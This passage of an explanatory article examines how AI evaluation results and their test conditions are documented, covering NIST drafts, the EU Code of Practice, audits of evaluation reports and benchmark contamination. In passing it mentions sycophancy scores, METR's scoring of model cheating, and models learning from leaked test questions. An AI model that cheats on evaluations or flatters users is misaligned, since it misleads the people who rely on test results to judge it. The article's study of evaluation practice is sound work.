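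According to Princeton University's comment, the NIST draft has a different weakness in that it treats repeated runs mainly as a way to reduce uncertainty at extra cost. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because two agents with the same average score can fail in different ways. For example, two agents might each complete 70% of tasks and look the same in a single run. If one always fails the same 30%, its operator can give those tasks to a person. If the other fails different tasks each time, nobody knows which ones to check.

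The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to say whether a claim applies to a system that helps a person or to one that acts alone. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be useful if someone checks its work, but inadequate if nobody does. Buyers are less likely to miss the level of autonomy if it is stated in the claim itself than if it is in an appendix.

NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft explicitly covers agents and focuses on how AI systems perform in the real world. Its four-stage method lets an organisation build a test around its own objectives, which should make the results more relevant to that organisation. However, results from customised tests are harder to compare. If two hospitals each design their own test, a third can't easily tell which of their systems is better. It would need a shared set of cases to compare them, plus some of its own cases to find out whether the better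 system suits its patients.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to creating a legal duty to address test conditions. According to the network, an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the result is true of the model under the test conditions and isn't caused by a fault in the test. Gringras's side experiment lacked it because his program mistook the word "I" for an answer option. Reproducibility means that another team using the same set-up would get much the same result. A test can have one of these qualities without the others. For instance, a test in a simulated office might produce the same failure rate every time and still poorly predict what an agent does with real email.

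External validity is the hardest of the three for a developer to demonstrate. The developer has to list the test conditions and also give some reason to believe that the result carries over to other conditions. One such reason would be a forecast checked against real use, like OpenAI's simulated deployments.

The Code is voluntary and binds only the companies that sign it. Signing gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which applies to them either way. The requirement also covers only certain risks. Carro and colleagues describe it as a duty to run state-of-the-art evaluations relevant to a given systemic risk, which is a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The company selling the pharmacy assistant would not have to demonstrate external validity under the Code merely because it built its product on such a model.

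Other official frameworks have been less specific. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 of them, including laws, international statements, standards and company policies, and recorded whether each required or recommended reporting on nine topics. Among the six governments' rules, only the EU's covered all nine, and the researchers assessed those using a draft of the Code. Only two of the 21 called for evaluators to report their access and resources. Each topic was scored yes or no, so a brief recommendation counted as much as a detailed requirement.

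More formal standards may follow. In July, NIST published *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), one of its "zero drafts", which are early texts offered to the organisations that write technical standards. Its scope includes lists of fields that documentation for a model or dataset should or could contain. NIST expects such drafts to change if those organisations take them up.

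### What published reports leave out

Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between October 2023 and February 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They rated each report on nine topics, giving 0 points for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The average score was 0.86, slightly below the score for minimal information.

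| Topic | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the test covers | 1.25 |
| How the test works | 1.15 |
| Justification of choices | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators are | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity, such as conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

The low score for access and resources matters most for applying a result, because it covers whether the safeguards were on and how much time and computing power the evaluators had. Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information on this topic, and none covered it comprehensively. No report stated what would make its findings obsolete.

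Disclosure varied even within one company. Four Google DeepMind reports scored between 0.56 and 1.44, so the company could probably have disclosed some of the missing details. The scores measure only how much a report disclosed. A report could earn full marks for saying that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why, and a badly designed test could score well if the report described it fully.

Only four of the 20 reports date from 2025, and two of those came from the same company, DeepSeek. They average 0.64, but the sample is too small to show a trend. Carro and colleagues also examined more recent system cards from some of the largest developers, without scoring them. They found very little in them about why the developers had chosen particular benchmarks, whether they had run others without reporting them, or whether test questions overlapped with the training data. If a developer runs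 20 benchmarks, beats its rival on ten and publishes only those ten, each score can be accurate while the comparison is misleading.

Research papers have similar gaps. Pattnayak and Bhatia audited 55 papers on language-model pipelines from 2022 to 2025. Of these, 75% lacked randomness controls, such as the fixed starting number that lets someone repeat a random process, and 61% lacked records of the system's intermediate steps.

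The second gap matters more for anyone trying to understand a failure. Gringras discovered that map-reduce was dropping the answer options only by recording the messages inside the harness. Similarly, the Princeton researchers found from the transcripts of a simulated customer-service test that the most common rule violation was getting a charge or refund wrong, which the final scores did not show. A company could respond to that finding by having a person approve refunds.

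Ghosh and colleagues conducted the largest audit, covering about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one of the few fields the researchers consider the minimum for repeating a test. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of agents, the evaluation plan and limits were always missing.

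The software behind these figures takes its data from existing databases and leaderboards, so it may count a setting as missing even if a paper's appendix describes it. The finding that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the desired documentation has a similar problem. Much of that documentation comes from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, which had matching entries for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The audit is therefore better evidence that readers of public databases can't find the test conditions than that evaluators never recorded them. Either way, a buyer comparing scores on a leaderboard is missing much the same information.

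The 96.5% also gives equal weight to very different omissions. A report that omits the temperature setting fails the minimum, while one that gives the temperature and output limit for an ordinary benchmark passes even if it omits the system prompt. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind Evaluation Cards, now uses its website to ask developers for a longer list of details, including the reasoning budget, the harness and its version, how the system handles long contexts, and the number of attempts.

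Ghosh and colleagues found 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results. On average, the developers' entries contained none of the basic fields needed to repeat the test, while the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them. These pairs are a small part of the collection, but they allow a fairer comparison than one between all developers and all evaluators, because both groups reported on the same models and benchmarks.

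Independent checks were rare. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. There were 181 groups of results in which different organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Differences in test conditions probably explain some of this disagreement, but chance may explain some too, because the threshold ignores the number of questions. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, two identical tests will differ by more than 5 percentage points about a third of the time.

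### Cost and unused forms

Fuller reporting takes time, and Staufer and colleagues accept that the burden may be heaviest for small organisations and urgent evaluations. Money spent on documentation also can't be spent on testing. If an evaluator can afford either another 500 test cases or a careful account of the first 500, the account isn't obviously worth more.

Much of the record should take little extra work, however, because the evaluator has to choose a model version, a prompt and a token budget before the test can run. The network recommends using standard evaluation software that logs such settings, and saving the exact version of the test code with the results. Software could then fill in most of the technical entries. A person would still have to write the claim and the list of uses that the test does not cover, which are short but require judgement.

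McCaslin and colleagues argue that a common standard can save time, since developers often write their reports under release deadlines and have to decide what to include. They provide a three-page template. ISED adds that disclosure should be in proportion to the system's potential impact and risk. For example, a tool that suggests titles for office memos needs a less detailed record than one that suggests drug doses.

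Ghosh and colleagues are less optimistic about forms. They argue that manual checklists duplicate work and that evaluators have not widely used them, so their own system uses existing data. A developer can adopt the model card format and still leave out most of the test conditions, so the success of model cards does not refute this argument. But automatic collection can't recover a condition that nobody recorded.

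### Dangerous details and leaked questions

Where a detail would help attackers, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including a statement from that body in the public report. ISED recommends giving the public a general description, trusted bodies more detail, and the developer the full details of any weakness so that it can fix it.

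A statement from an independent body is only as reliable as the body's access and expertise. "We reviewed the method and found it adequate" would reassure few careful readers unless the reviewers also said what they had seen and checked. The need for secrecy can justify withholding particular contents of a test, but seldom its basic conditions. An evaluator can report the model version, the token budget and whether the safeguards were on without helping anyone make a weapon.

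Contamination is a separate reason to keep test questions private. ISED proposes holding back part of each benchmark, which also lets evaluators detect contamination. Suppose an evaluator publishes 400 of 500 questions, chosen at random, and keeps the other 100 private. If a later model gets 90% of the public questions right and 70% of the private ones, the 20-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, and the model has probably learned from the published questions.

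ISED warns that developers can use published test questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators may have to withhold a large proportion of the questions. NIST has begun a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Readers cannot inspect the questions in such a programme, so they depend even more on a good description of the test. NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

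### Box-ticking

A template can encourage evaluators to fill in every field without telling readers anything useful. For example, they could write "results may not generalise to all settings" under "limitations" for any test. The reports that Staufer and colleagues scored suggest that this already happens. Eighteen of the 20 mentioned limitations, but usually in general terms and without linking them to specific choices in the method. ISED also warns that rigid templates may encourage evaluators to game them.

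Staufer and colleagues try to prevent this by asking evaluators to justify their choices as well as list them. Someone evaluating a pharmacy assistant would have to explain, for example, why 200 higher-risk questions were enough, which is harder to do with a stock phrase. Carro and colleagues add that a form completed after the test can make questionable practices look respectable. An evaluator who has dropped the worst results can still describe the remaining ones in full detail. If the plan was registered in advance, anyone who compares it with the report can see that results are missing.

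Ghosh and colleagues show readers which fields are empty instead of assigning grades, rankings or pass marks. This reduces the temptation to fill a field with something meaningless. Some temptation remains because their software also calculates how complete each benchmark's documentation is, and a buyer or regulator could turn that number into a target.

No template can guarantee that its entries are true. Anthropic's evaluators believed that their test machines had no internet access, and would have said so on any form. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that other industries deal with false statements through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. An inspector can at least check a specific entry such as "internet access blocked", whereas a vague one such as "tested in a secure environment" is very hard to disprove.

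### Whether readers use the conditions

A complete record can't affect a decision if the person deciding sees only the score. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, who suggested that evaluators currently use these reports more than policymakers do. Evaluators use them to repeat tests and improve their elicitation methods. Policymakers have less time and technical knowledge, and tend to read them at a high level.

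Ghosh and colleagues therefore present the same record in two ways. Researchers can see the individual settings, while the default summary uses plain sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." All the policy specialists they interviewed wanted such clear conclusions. But a summary can omit the most important condition. The software reduces the details of a scoring method to a sentence such as "Higher scores rank higher", which would not help readers interpret METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, because those estimates depended heavily on how METR scored cheating.

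The evidence that such displays improve decisions is still weak. Ghosh and colleagues report that their interviewees were generally positive, and one said that the system saved a lot of time. But people often speak kindly of a tool to those who made it, and a tool can save time without improving decisions. The researchers plan more systematic user studies. Carro and colleagues note that preregistration tends to reduce false positive findings in other sciences. That is a good reason to expect more reliable reports, but it doesn't show that readers will apply them correctly.

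An experiment could test whether reporting test conditions changes buyers' decisions. Researchers could ask two groups of buyers to choose a model for a product that uses map-reduce, and show both groups Gringras's sycophancy scores for direct calls, on which Opus did much better than Llama 4. Only the second group would also learn that the scores came from direct calls, and that Opus's lead almost disappeared with map-reduce. If Llama 4 were much cheaper, buyers who knew this would have good reason to consider it. If the second group chose Opus just as often as the first, the extra information would have made no difference.
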